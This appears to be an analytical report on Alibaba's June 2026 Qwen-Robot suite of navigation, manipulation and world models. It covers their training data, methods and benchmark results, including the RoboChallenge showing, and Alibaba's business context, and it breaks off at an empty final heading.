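# Qwen-Robot's place in Alibaba's AI investment and China's embodied-AI push

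## What embodied AI is and what Alibaba announced in June 2026

The Qwen-Robot Suite is a set of three AI models for robots that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 16 June 2026. Qwen-RobotNav steers a robot from place to place, Qwen-RobotManip moves robot arms and grippers, and Qwen-RobotWorld generates video of how a scene will look after an action. They are the first robot models in Alibaba's Qwen family, which previously covered text, speech and images. Alibaba said in a press release, published by Mid-East.Info as *Entering the Physical AI Era*, that selected Alibaba Cloud robotics customers were already pilot testing the suite. It did not name the customers or describe what their robots were doing.

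Chen (2026), in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*, covered the launch for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and described it as part of a "global race" to take AI beyond the chatbot. Alibaba's headline result was first place on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that runs submitted models on real robots. Jungco (2026), in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen's First Suite of AI Models for Robots*, reports that the model won with a 45% success rate. It therefore failed more often than it succeeded, which is a reason for caution about claims that robots of this kind are nearly ready for work.

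### A robot looks for a suitcase

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a robot dog or a humanoid. "Physical AI", the phrase Alibaba prefers, means the same thing. Engineers call a particular robot body, with its own joints, grippers and cameras, an embodiment. A model that controls one embodiment well may be useless on another.

Alibaba has shown a robot doing roughly half the job of finding a lost suitcase and picking it up. Li Jia's (李佳) *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* (2026) describes a Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, being asked to look for a suitcase whose owner had forgotten where it was. The robot patrolled on its own, interpreted what its cameras showed and found the suitcase. Li doesn't describe the suitcase being picked up.

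To understand the request, the robot needs some general knowledge of suitcases, rooms and language. That knowledge comes from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The foundation models used here are Qwen's vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text. Given a photograph of a hallway, such a model can identify a suitcase behind the coat rack. The Qwen team built its navigation and manipulation models on models like this and put another one inside the world model to interpret instructions.

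Searching a house is a job for an "agent", an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, calling tools on the way ("agentic" is the adjective). The Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a general-purpose Qwen model does the planning and the navigation model is one of its tools. To find the suitcase, the planner might order, in words, a search of the bedroom. The navigation model turns that order into points on the floor for the robot to walk to. The planner then gets back a short written record of where the robot went and what was there, with references to a few stored images in case it needs to check them. If the suitcase isn't in the bedroom, the planner orders a search of the hall.

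Picking up the suitcase is a job for a vision-language-action model (VLA), such as Qwen-RobotManip. Like a vision-language model, a VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, but it outputs robot movements.

The remaining term is "world model", a model that predicts how a scene will look after an action. In the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) the Qwen team writes this as a function,

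$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the scene now, $a_t$ is the action and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results. In Qwen-RobotWorld the states are video frames and the action is an ordinary sentence. Someone could supply a picture of the hallway and the instruction "pull the suitcase out from behind the coat rack", and the model would generate a video of that happening, including, if it has learned its physics properly, the coat rack falling over. The attraction is mostly practical. Training a robot by letting it try things in a real house is slow and expensive, and sometimes dangerous, whereas it can drop an imaginary suitcase any number of times. Developers can also use the generated video as extra training material.

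### Why a model that can describe a suitcase cannot lift it

In its announcement, which Jungco quotes, the Qwen team wrote that "seeing is not acting." The phrase refers to a fairly concrete problem.

Take the sentence "there is a black suitcase behind the coat rack, with its handle up". It may be perfectly accurate, and a gripper can do nothing with it. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) the Qwen team writes the action of a simple two-jawed gripper at time $t$ as

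$$a_t = (p_t, R_t, w_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the gripper's position, which takes three numbers, $R_t$ is its orientation, which takes at least three more, and $w_t$ is the distance between its jaws. The robot therefore needs at least seven numbers, updated repeatedly throughout the movement, and the sentence about the coat rack contains none of them. The numbers also have to be precise, because a gripper that is off by several centimetres misses the object, while a description that vague can still be good. Unlike describing a photograph, moving also changes the scene. Once the robot has nudged the suitcase, it has to work from the new arrangement, so an early mistake makes the next movement harder.

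The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples that pair images and instructions with the right movements, but these are hard to get. A company training a language model can cheaply collect text that people have already put on the internet, whereas recordings of gripper positions usually have to be made on purpose. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs everything. DROID, one of the public datasets that the Qwen team used, has about 95,000 recorded movements from 86 real-world settings, totaling 500 hours. All of them were recorded on one model of arm, the Franka Panda.

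The Qwen team combined DROID, eight other public robot datasets and video of human hands into about 38,100 hours of data. About 24,800 of those hours are synthetic. To make them, the team took about 1,930 hours of video that people had filmed of their own hands at work, used software to erase the hands, and drew in robot arms following the same path, repeating this for 15 different two-armed robots. The total also includes the original hand videos. The remaining 11,400 hours or so are robot data, but about 3,600 of them come from a simulator. That leaves fewer than 8,000 hours of physical robots handling physical objects, less than one robot would record by working nonstop for a year.

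More hours of data would not automatically help, either. Two arms with different joints can lift the same suitcase along the same path and record quite different numbers, and the numbers change again if one team measures from the robot's base and another from its camera. The Qwen team argues that pooling such records without first converting them to a common form produces "interference rather than synergy". It blames this, along with the narrowness of the data, for the failure of earlier VLAs to cope with unfamiliar robots and surroundings, and its remedy is a shared format for movements. The team may overstate a problem it says it has solved, but the problem is easy to believe given how differently the same movement can be recorded.

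Training on movements can also weaken the general knowledge that made the vision-language model a useful starting point. The Qwen team reports that models trained only on navigation paths tend to lose their broader spatial reasoning and revert to reflex-like sequences of moves. A robot running such a model might walk smoothly but know little about where people keep suitcases. To limit this loss, the team reserved about 15% of the navigation model's training data for questions, descriptions and other vision-language material.

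### The parts of Alibaba involved

Alibaba is best known for online shopping, and a fairly small part of the group develops its robot models. Chen identifies the developer as Tongyi Lab, the research unit behind Qwen. Alibaba raised the lab's standing in the company shortly before the launch. In March 2026 it put Tongyi Lab, Qwen and three other units into a new business group called Alibaba Token Hub, which chief executive Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) runs directly, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). (A token is a fragment of text or other data that a model processes, and the usual unit for billing.) In April Wu made the lab its own business unit under Zhou Jingren, who also became chief AI architect on a new technology committee that Wu leads, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit*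 (2026).

The robot models come from a group that reports to Alibaba's chief executive, but that doesn't necessarily make robots a priority. Alibaba said the group would focus on AI work platforms for companies, which are very different from robots.

Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power and access to AI models, and its customers include the companies testing Qwen-Robot. T-Head designs Alibaba's chips, which the cloud business uses in its data centres. Alibaba reported in its results for the quarter to June 2026 that it had combined T-Head with its cloud business as AI Cloud and Compute Services.

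DAMO Academy, a separate Alibaba research arm, also makes robot models. Its interests are wide, and the annual report Alibaba published in 2025 mentions its AI screening for several kinds of cancer. DAMO's *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) followed the Qwen launch by about a month, so Alibaba has at least two laboratories working on much the same problem.

### Who makes the body, the model and the computer

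Robotics companies are not all in the same business, and a single robot can combine products from at least three of them. Unitree made the body of the Go2 that went looking for a suitcase, and Alibaba made the navigation model. The Qwen team tried two ways of running the model with a Go2. In one, the model ran on a Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots from the American chip company Nvidia. In the other, the robot sent its camera images over a network to a remote server and received its next movements back.

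Unitree, AgiBot and AgileX are Chinese companies that sell robot bodies. Jungco points out that China is already strong in robot hardware, thanks to its factories and supply chains. The Qwen team tested its manipulation model, Qwen-RobotManip, on four platforms, including AgileX's two-armed robot. Hardware makers can also supply training data, as AgiBot's own robots did for the largest set of real-robot recordings in the model's training material, about 2,400 hours.

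Makers of robot models supply the software that decides how a robot's body moves. Besides Alibaba, they include Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the American start-up Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 is one of the models the Qwen team compares its own with. These companies want their models to work on as many kinds of robot as possible, because each new kind brings possible customers. This is one reason Alibaba's press release emphasizes moving between different kinds of robot hardware.

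Sellers of computing power provide the chips and servers used to train and run the models, so they can profit whichever robot or model wins, as long as their machines are used. How much computing robots will need is unclear. The Qwen team reports that training the larger version of its navigation model took 2,816 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about fifteen days on eight chips. That figure excludes training the underlying vision-language model, a far bigger job, and other robot models may need much more computing. Adapting an existing model for robots at that scale will not fill many data centres, but running the models all day for large numbers of robots might.

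Whether the model runs in a data centre or on the robot matters a lot to a cloud company, and the Go2 tests provide slight evidence on which works better. The remote server took 196 milliseconds on average to return a movement, including network delay, while the robot's onboard computer took 204. But the server's times varied more and occasionally jumped, and the Qwen team judged the onboard computer more dependable for jobs such as following a moving person. A robot maker could reasonably choose either option based on these results.

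Some companies do more than one of these things. Nvidia sells the chips and also makes a robot model, GR00T. Alibaba makes robot models and sells computing power. Its best-known pledge, made in February 2025, was for the computing business, and committed at least 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. China's government also promotes embodied AI as national policy. Qwen-Robot could be a product in its own right, competing with Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence to supply the models that control other companies' machines. Or it could mainly be a way to bring robot makers to Alibaba Cloud, in which case it might be worth having even if it earned very little itself.

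## The three Qwen-Robot models and how they work

Qwen-Robot's value to robot makers and to Alibaba Cloud depends partly on what is in it and who can run it. The Qwen team started each of the three models from a different vision-language model and trained it on different material. In its three technical reports, the team never describes a robot that uses all three models.

| Model | Starting model | Output | Training material |
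|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen3.5-4B | A short run of arm and gripper movements | About 38,160 hours of handling, mostly synthetic |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen3-VL | Eight points to move through | 15.6 million samples |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen2.5-VL | Video | 8.6 million video-text pairs |

This is Qwen's first suite for robots, but *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a technical report from the month before the launch, had already described a single model for both manipulation and navigation. That model reached the destination on 59.6% of routes in RxR, a test of following written directions through simulated copies of real buildings. RobotNav reached it on 73.4% with one camera and 76.5% with four. Using a separate model for navigation may have helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

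### Qwen-RobotManip: eighty numbers for any robot

RobotManip has two parts. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes in the camera images and the instruction. A much smaller network, the "action expert", turns its output into a short sequence of movements called a chunk.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. In training, the Qwen team takes a recorded movement $a$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

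$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

At $t=0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the recorded movement. The network learns to output $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. On a real robot there is no recording, so the network starts from noise and takes four steps, recomputing the direction each time. This method handles tasks with several good solutions. For example, a gripper can go around a cup on the left or the right, but a network trained to give one best guess tends to average the two paths and hit the cup.

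The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes a single format for representing the movements of robots with different parts. The format has 80 slots, and each robot fills in the ones that apply to it. Each arm has 29 slots: seven for joint positions, nine for the position and orientation of the gripper, one for how far the gripper is open, and twelve for the finger joints of a robot hand. Two arms take up 58 slots, which leaves 22 for things like the speed of a wheeled base.

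A Franka Panda has one arm, seven joints and a simple gripper. To describe its current state it fills 17 places and leaves 63 at zero. Those zeros could do damage. If training scored them, the model would get credit for predicting that a missing second arm stays still, and it might carry the habit over to robots that do have a second arm. The team therefore adds a mask, a matching list of ones and zeros that marks which places count. For a single example, the error that training tries to reduce is

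$$E = \frac{\sum_{k,j} m_{kj}\,(\hat v_{kj}-v_{kj})^2}{\sum_{k,j} m_{kj}}$$

where $k$ runs over the time steps within the chunk and $j$ over the 80 places. $\hat v$ is the direction the model outputs, $v$ is the correct one and $m$ is the mask. Wherever $m$ is zero, the error vanishes. Training averages $E$ over many examples, so the division matters too. Without it, a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands would pull on the training several times harder than a Franka. The mask also blanks out faulty stretches of a recording, and the moments after a filmed human hand leaves the picture.

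A common data format helps only if datasets use the same conventions within it. While cleaning the data, the team found that public datasets used different joint-angle conventions for the same model of robot. In the RoboMIND dataset's recordings of UR-type arms, 81% of episodes failed a check that commands and movements were consistent, and the team discarded them.

### Measuring movement from the camera

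Another difficulty is deciding where to measure gripper positions from. Suppose two robot arms each slide a cup 10 cm to the right in the camera image. One arm's base faces the same way as the camera, and the other's is turned a quarter turn to the left. If each arm measures from its own base, with forward first and left second, the first records $(0, -10, 0)$ and the second records $(-10, 0, 0)$, even though the movement looks the same in both images.

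RobotManip measures the change in the gripper's position from the camera instead, so both arms record 10 cm to the right. With $R$ as the rotation between the gripper's axes and the camera's, the conversion is

$$\Delta p_{\text{cam}} = R\,\Delta p_{\text{grip}}, \qquad \Delta Q_{\text{cam}} = R\,\Delta Q_{\text{grip}}\,R^{-1}$$

for the shift in position $\Delta p$ and the turn $\Delta Q$. Movements that look alike now have similar numbers, which is what a model that works from pictures needs.

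The drawback is that someone has to calibrate the camera by measuring exactly where it sits relative to the arm, both for the training data and on the customer's robot. For recordings without those measurements, the team sets a flag and the model uses movements measured from the robot's base instead.

There is decent evidence that a shared way of expressing gripper movements helps the model transfer skills between robots. The team trained one model on 6,000 demonstrations from one type of two-armed robot and 130 from another, then gave the second robot four jobs that it had no demonstrations of. The model succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts with the full scheme and in 5 of 40 without the shared way of expressing movements.

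### Recent history and joint training

Two robots of the same make can behave differently if, for example, one has a worn gripper or a slower controller. One version of RobotManip therefore takes in some of the robot's recent history along with the current images. Each piece of history contains what the cameras recorded, the robot's state and the movements it then carried out. This gives the model information about problems such as a gripper that has been closing late, without changing the model's parameters.

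A robot's next movement usually resembles its last one, so a model that always gets the latest history during training can score well by copying it. The Qwen team found that such a model had low training error but did badly at actual tasks. The team instead drew the history from a random point in the episode during training, so that copying doesn't help, and supplied the latest history only when the robot is working.

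Using history has drawbacks. In tests on an early version, the action expert produced jittery movements with its usual four steps and needed ten. Real robots running the model also tend to hesitate at the start of a job, because the history is blank then and resembles that of a robot standing still. A customer who wants a quick start may prefer the version without history.

To keep the general knowledge of the underlying Qwen model, the team mixed one part vision-language data with every nine parts robot data. The vision-language data has about 28 million items, most of them familiar material such as questions about pictures, charts and documents. For some robot-specific items, another Qwen model described moments in recordings, including what was in the scene, how far the task had progressed and what the next movement should be. That model had access to later frames, but RobotManip gets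 only the current images when it trains on the answers. Leaving out the vision-language data lowered success on the hardest version of one simulated test from 62.6% to 54.4%, so it seems well worth including as a tenth of the training mix.

The Qwen team stresses that it used only open-source robot datasets and human videos, which is true of the movement data, but the vision-language data includes proprietary material. An outside laboratory could therefore rebuild most, but not all, of the training set.

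### Redrawing human hands as robots

Most of the movement data comes from people. The corpus breaks down as follows.

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-armed robots | 3,808 | 10% |
| Two-armed robots | 6,744 | 18% |
| Mobile robots and humanoids | 868 | 2% |
| Video of human hands | 1,933 | 5% |
| Human hands redrawn as robots | 24,808 | 65% |

The first three rows, 11,420 hours in all, include the simulated recordings.

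Redrawing starts with the hand. For every frame the team has the positions of 21 points on each hand, and from these it has to work out what a gripper with two jaws would be doing. The thumb stands in for one jaw. The other is a "virtual finger", a blend of the index and middle fingertips:

$$k_{\text{vf}} = 0.7\,k_{\text{index}} + 0.3\,k_{\text{middle}}, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}(k_{\text{thumb}} + k_{\text{vf}}), \qquad w = \lVert k_{\text{thumb}} - k_{\text{vf}} \rVert$$

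The gripper's position $p$ is halfway between the thumb and the virtual finger, and its opening $w$ is the distance between them. If a person pinches a handle 4 cm thick, the software puts the centre of the gripper 2 cm from each side and opens the jaws to 4 cm. The conversion ignores the ring and little fingers, so anything they contributed to the grip is lost.

Next the software removes the person. One program outlines the human arm in each frame and another fills the hole with plausible background. The original scene had no robot, so the software must then choose where to place one. It tries a grid of positions for the base and keeps the one from which the arm can reach the largest share of the important points on the path. It repeats the search for each of the 15 robots, since a spot that suits a long arm may be useless for a short one. Finally, a physics simulator bends the robot's joints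 to follow the path and draws the arm into the video, using estimated depth to hide the parts that should be behind objects. The team also slows everything down by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the source, because people handle things much faster than teleoperated robots do.

Converting all 1,933 hours of video for each of the fifteen robots could have produced about 29,000 hours of data. The team got 24,808 hours, about one-seventh less, presumably because some conversions were discarded when a robot's arm could not follow the hand or the result failed a check.

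The data is less valuable than the 24,808-hour total suggests. It contains at most 1,933 hours of different behaviour, repeated with different robot arms. No robot gripped anything in the videos. When a cup rises, it is because a person lifted it, and the gripper drawn on top may not have been able to hold it. The Qwen team lists errors from converting hands to grippers, and flaws in the filled-in background, among the limits on the data's quality.

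To test whether redrawing helped, the team trained three versions of the model for the same number of steps: one on robot data alone, one with raw hand video mixed in and one with the redrawn video. On a simulated test that changed lighting, backgrounds, clutter and table height all at once, they succeeded 54.7%, 55.0% and 58.7% of the time, respectively. Raw hand video hardly helped on that test. Redrawn video added four points over robot data alone, a useful gain but a smaller one than a reader might expect from the source of 65% of the hours.

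### Qwen-RobotNav: a path and an adjustable memory

RobotNav takes an instruction and camera images, and outputs eight waypoints. Each waypoint is a position on the ground and a heading, $(x, y, \theta)$. The robot's own controller then moves the legs or wheels. The Qwen team trained versions with two, four and eight billion parameters.

Five types of task share this output. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* lists 5.63 million samples for following written directions, about 3.2 million for driving a car, 2 million for searching for an object, about 1.5 million for following a person, and just under 1 million for going to a given point. Nearly all the remaining samples are vision-language data.

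The sample counts are not improper, but they overstate how varied the data is. Each sample is one moment of one journey, so the 15.6 million samples cover fewer separate journeys. The 5.63 million come from about 30,000 routes. The team replayed these routes with different camera arrangements, reworded the instructions and used a Qwen image editor to make the simulator's pictures look like photographs. The driving total also counts the same stretch of road several times, with different amounts of information supplied.

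To train RobotNav for object search, the team generated simulated paths that wander. At each junction the robot takes a random branch, and at a dead end it backs out and tries another. Simulators can easily produce the shortest path to a hidden object, but a model trained on such paths learns to walk straight to objects it has no way of locating. Training on wandering paths makes RobotNav's searches thorough but rather long. On one test with everyday object names, the four-billion-parameter version found 57.7% of the familiar kinds of object, compared with 55.3% for ABot-N0, a model from Alibaba's mapping business Amap. On a measure that also rewards short routes, RobotNav scored lower, with 24.4 to ABot-N0's 32.1.

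The most distinctive part of the design is the memory. A robot with four cameras that has taken fifty steps has 200 pictures, far too many to process in full. Some earlier models thin the pictures out evenly and others keep only the latest. Neither rule suits every job, since a robot following directions may need to recall a doorway from a minute ago, while one following a person mostly needs the last few frames. RobotNav leaves the choice open. Whoever calls the model sets a total budget of tokens for pictures, and the software divides it according to a weight for each time step $t$ and camera $c$:

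$$W_{t,c} = \exp\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{t}{T-1}\right) w_c$$

Of the $T$ time steps kept, $t=0$ is the oldest and $t=T-1$ is the newest. The setting $\gamma$ controls how quickly old pictures fade, and $w_c$ is the importance of the camera. With $\gamma = 2$, the newest picture from a camera gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of the oldest. If $w_c$ is 2 for the front camera and 0.5 for the rear one, the newest front view outweighs the oldest rear view by about 30 to 1. A minimum and a maximum on each picture's share reduce this difference. The software then shrinks each picture to fit its share, so old views lose detail before they disappear.

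During training, the team picked these settings at random for every sample so that the model would work with any reasonable choice. The settings have only a modest effect. In a trial on 500 routes, increasing the budget from 2,048 to 4,608 tokens raised the success rate from 70.8% to 74.6%, and some of that gain could be due to chance.

Another model can call RobotNav much as a program calls a function. It supplies an instruction, the memory settings and one of four modes (following directions, going to a point, searching for an object, or tracking), and it can change any of these between calls. To search a large room, for example, the calling model can set a big budget and use pictures from the whole episode, then switch to recent pictures once the object is in view.

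### How well RobotNav works

RobotNav follows directions well, but its lead over the strongest earlier model in the comparison, OmniNav, is small. On the RxR test, RobotNav's largest version scored 76.5% and OmniNav scored 73.6%. On R2R, a similar test with shorter directions, the lead was 2.6 points. The Qwen team emphasizes the model's 12.1-point lead on RxR over NavFoM, an earlier general navigation model.

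In tests of following a person, RobotNav has the highest tracking rate, 90.0%, but succeeds in only 77.4% of episodes, compared with 86.9% for ABot-N0. The team suggests that RobotNav declares success less readily. That may be right, but they didn't test it.

Driving is RobotNav's weakest area. It scored 91.4 on the NAVSIM benchmark, close to the human score of 94.8, when the team supplied the car's true path over the previous three frames. Without that path it scored 79.5, below most of the specialist driving models in the comparison. The team also tested RobotNav on AlpaSim, a driving simulator it had not trained on. The eight-billion-parameter version left the road in 27% of scenarios and had an at-fault close encounter in 22%. Its overall score was 0.17, against 0.72 for a model designed for that setting. These results qualify the inclusion of "autonomous driving" in RobotNav's list of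 abilities. The model is not fit for use in a car, and Alibaba has not suggested using it in one.

The most relevant results for the agent idea come from embodied question answering, in which a robot explores a building to answer questions such as whether the kitchen light is on. On one benchmark, RobotNav with Qwen3.6-Plus as planner answered 76.7% of questions correctly and used 77% fewer steps than the best earlier system, which scored 69.2%. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from RobotNav, because the team did not try the same planner with a different navigation model. The planner clearly matters, since replacing it with the slightly older Qwen3.5-Plus lowered the score to 74.1%.

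### The search for a green umbrella

In an indoor demonstration of the models, a user tells a real robot that they may have left a green umbrella at Cotti Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, and asks it to check whether the umbrella is still there and to note anything interesting on the way.

The request contains no route. The planner has to work out that the robot should go to the coffee shop and look for an umbrella there. It first examines the surroundings to locate the robot, then picks out landmarks and chooses a corridor that probably leads towards the shops. RobotNav then moves the robot down the corridor.

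The planner saves notes between stretches of walking. For example, it records an Alibaba logo and uses it to refine its estimate of the robot's location, then sends the robot on towards the shop. When the cameras pick up a green umbrella, the planner outputs that there appears to be one at Cotti Coffee. The whole exchange takes more than twenty turns.

The planner handled the language, the notes and the final judgement, and RobotNav handled the walking. RobotManip and RobotWorld took no part. Bringing the umbrella back would have required an arm controlled by RobotManip, which the team does not show. The demonstration is a single run. The team describes others, including one in which a robot dog walked 21.78 metres through an unfamiliar exhibition hall and then backed up to where it started, but gives no count of attempts or failures for any of them. The runs show that the arrangement can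 work in a real building, but not how reliably.

### Qwen-RobotWorld: video from a sentence

RobotWorld is by far the largest of the three. It pairs a 20-billion-parameter video generator with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which interprets the instruction. The Qwen team left Qwen2.5-VL unchanged during training. Like RobotManip's action expert, the generator starts from noise and gradually refines it, but it produces a video. The first frame, which shows the current scene, stays fixed, and the model generates the frames that follow.

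About 70% of the training videos show robots, human hands, vehicles or indoor walks, and the rest are general footage. The first group mainly shows objects being handled. The videos cover more than 20 kinds of body and over 500 kinds of action, and describing every action in words gives them a common format. Unlike joint angles, "Grasp the red cup and lift it" applies equally well to a two-jawed gripper and a humanoid.

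That makes the captions very important. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* describes how an annotating model first identifies the goal of each clip, then the movements in detail, then their visible effects on the objects. From those notes it writes one caption of 50 to 100 words and another of 15 to 30. Training uses each half the time, so the finished model accepts either a detailed description or a brief order.

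The team proposes using RobotWorld to produce extra training video, to provide a virtual environment for testing a control model, and to help a robot plan by previewing an action. The team reports no experiment in which RobotWorld improved a robot's control in any of these ways. RobotManip's hours of synthetic data came from the simulator and editing software described above, not from RobotWorld.

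Extra training video looks the closest of the three to being practical. In one mode, RobotWorld takes a video of a person at work with the hands blanked out and a crude simulated clip of a robot making the same movement, then generates a realistic video of the robot doing the job. This mode could replace the drawn-on arms in RobotManip's data with arms that have proper light and shadow.

RobotWorld takes instructions in words, which makes it general but also makes it harder to use for testing a control model. A control model like RobotManip outputs exact numbers, and its developers want to know whether those numbers will lift the suitcase or miss the handle. An instruction in words doesn't specify those numbers, so RobotWorld might generate a video of a successful lift when the movement under test would have failed. The team says the applications need "task-specific adaptation", and solving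 this problem seems to be a large part of that.

RobotWorld came first on two of four benchmarks for generated video. It scored 4.60 on EWMBench, against 4.05 for the runner-up, and 4.952 on DreamGen Bench, against 4.758. EWMBench has only 21 samples, which is few for ranking eleven models. RobotWorld came third on WorldModelBench, behind Google's Veo 3 and Alibaba's own general video model Wan 2.6, and fourth on PBench. DreamGen Bench and PBench both use Qwen2.5-VL to judge part of the score, and RobotWorld uses a model from the same family to interpret its instructions, so those two results may be biased in its favor.

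The team claims "perfect physics adherence" for RobotWorld in four WorldModelBench categories: Newton's laws, conservation of mass, fluids and gravity. RobotWorld scored 0.94 in the fifth category, which tests whether solid objects pass through each other. That category may matter most for a robot that has to grip objects.

### Failures and physical safety

Among the Qwen-Robot reports, only the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* discusses limitations, in one paragraph near the end. Besides the flaws in the redrawn data, the Qwen team acknowledges that most of its tests under unfamiliar conditions took place in simulation, and that the model is too slow for jobs that need reactions within a fraction of a second. It is slow because it runs on a remote server and sends its movements to the robot over Wi-Fi. To hide the delay, it computes the next chunk of movements while the robot is still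 carrying out the last. The team does not describe what the arm does if the connection drops.

None of the three reports discusses physical safety. They don't mention limits on speed or force, emergency stops, or real-world trials in which a person gets in the way. This is fairly normal for a research report, but it is a real gap for a model that Alibaba's customers are already trying on robots. Those customers may have safeguards of their own.

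RobotNav's results tables show that its largest version had a collision rate of 5.7% in simulated person-following, better than ABot-N0's 8.54% but worse than the 1.65% of a specialist tracking model. The results were more worrying in a test with simulated robots that can fall over. RobotNav reached its destination more often than any earlier model in that test, but its fall rate was 4.05, about nine times the 0.45 of the best earlier navigator. The Qwen team reports the success but doesn't comment on the falls.

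### What Alibaba has released

Qwen's language models became popular largely because Alibaba published their weights. The Context's *Qwen Ships a Robot Foundation Model Suite* (2026), written on launch day, interprets the robot suite as a repeat of that approach, "open weights plus open distribution", intended to make Qwen the standard open base for robots.

The evidence that the models are open is mixed. The Qwen team writes that it is releasing two versions of RobotManip, one that uses recent history and one that doesn't. The RobotManip and RobotNav reports each include a code repository address, but the RobotWorld report only links to a blog post. The reports don't specify a licence for any of the models, and the weights apparently weren't available to download at launch. A repository address doesn't make the weights open, and until a licence exists, a robot maker can't safely build a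 product on a model even if it has the files.

Whether Alibaba releases the weights matters considerably to its cloud business. RobotNav's four-billion-parameter version already runs on a computer small enough for a robot dog to carry. With open weights, a company like Unitree could install it on every machine it sells without paying Alibaba, although some of those companies might then rent Alibaba's servers to adapt it. If Alibaba keeps the weights, robot makers have to go to Alibaba for the model itself. The only outside users Alibaba mentioned at launch were the cloud customers in its pilot.

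## The RoboChallenge result and what it shows

Most published test results for Qwen-Robot come from the Qwen team's own experiments. The main exception is RoboChallenge, where another organisation owns the robots and its staff set up and watch each attempt.

### Thirty tasks around a table

Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, built RoboChallenge with staff from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The paper *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet of ten robots of four types: the one-armed UR5, Franka Panda and ARX5, and the two-armed Cobot Magic ALOHA. The first set of tasks, Table30, has 30 household and office jobs, such as putting a cup on a coaster, plugging in a network cable and making a vegetarian sandwich. Entrants get up to 1,000 recorded demonstrations of each task for training. Robots then attempt each task ten times,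 for 300 attempts in all.

The layout of the objects can affect the result as much as the model does. Yakefu and colleagues found that people testing their own model tended to find positions where it did well and keep using them. RoboChallenge's testers therefore see a picture of the required starting scene laid over the live camera view and move the objects until the two match.

RoboChallenge reports a success rate, which is the share of attempts that complete the task, and a process score, which also gives credit for partial progress. For opening a drawer, the robot earns two points for reaching it, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning to its starting position. It loses half a point for each retry. The robot makes ten attempts, worth up to ten points each, so the task score is out of 100.

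Entrants can train a separate model for each task or enter the generalist track, where one model must handle all the tasks for a given type of robot. The name "generalist" slightly overstates how general each model must be, since the rules allow four models, one for each type of robot.

### A lead that comes from one robot

RobotManip had a 45% success rate and a process score of 59.83 on the generalist track. The Qwen team entered it anonymously as "Lira", and Li reports that a second version, "Atlas", came second. DM0, the best rival in the team's comparison, had a 37% success rate and a process score of 48.43. The team calls its lead over DM0 a 20% relative improvement. RobotManip's success rate was eight percentage points higher, a relative gain of about 22%.

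The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives results for every task, and adding them up by robot produces a surprise.

| Robot | Tasks | RobotManip successes | DM0 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA (two arms) | 11 | 46 of 110 | 21 of 110 |
| ARX5 | 11 | 51 of 110 | 50 of 110 |
| UR5 | 6 | 31 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Franka Panda | 2 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Total | 30 | 135 of 300 | 111 of 300 |

On the three one-armed robots, DM0 had 90 successes and RobotManip had 89. RobotManip's whole lead comes from the two-armed ALOHA, where it did much better. The Qwen team attributes RobotManip's strength there to the two-armed recordings in its training data and to the human videos redrawn as robots. That's plausible, since those two sources make up more than four-fifths of the training hours.

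RobotManip succeeded ten times out of ten on four tasks: putting a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls, turning on a tap and placing plates in a rack. It put a pen into a pencil case nine times. It poured fries onto a plate three times, a task the four rivals in the comparison failed every time, and made a sandwich once.

It never completed eight of the tasks: opening a drawer, putting a can opener in a drawer, watering a plant, wiping a table, sticking tape to a box, shredding paper, sorting books and pressing three buttons in order. It came close on some of them, scoring 72.5 process points for wiping the table. It scored 47 for opening the drawer, which is about what an arm would get for reaching the handle and turning its gripper every time but never pulling the drawer open. DM0 opened the drawer nine times.

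The button task earned no points. Yakefu and colleagues found that models did worst on tasks where the same view recurs at different stages, because a model that gets only the current image can't tell which stage it has reached. That may be what went wrong here.

RobotManip was better at recovering from slips. While sorting electronic products, it dropped an object twice and succeeded on the third try. The Qwen team saw similar retries in picking, pouring, folding and wiping tasks, and suggests that the model learned them from demonstrations in which people made mistakes and corrected them.

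The generalist entry for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model, scored only 17.67%, compared with 45% for RobotManip. But college volunteers trained that entry, and the generalist recipe that Yakefu and colleagues describe used only about 50 demonstrations per task. The Qwen team says it uses all the demonstrations available, so part of the gap may come from the amount of data. When RoboChallenge's own staff trained π0.5 separately for each task in 2025, it scored 42.67% for success and 61.84 for process. RobotManip roughly matched that with at most four models instead of thirty, which is real progress, though less dramatic than its lead over the generalist entry.

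### What 45% would mean at work

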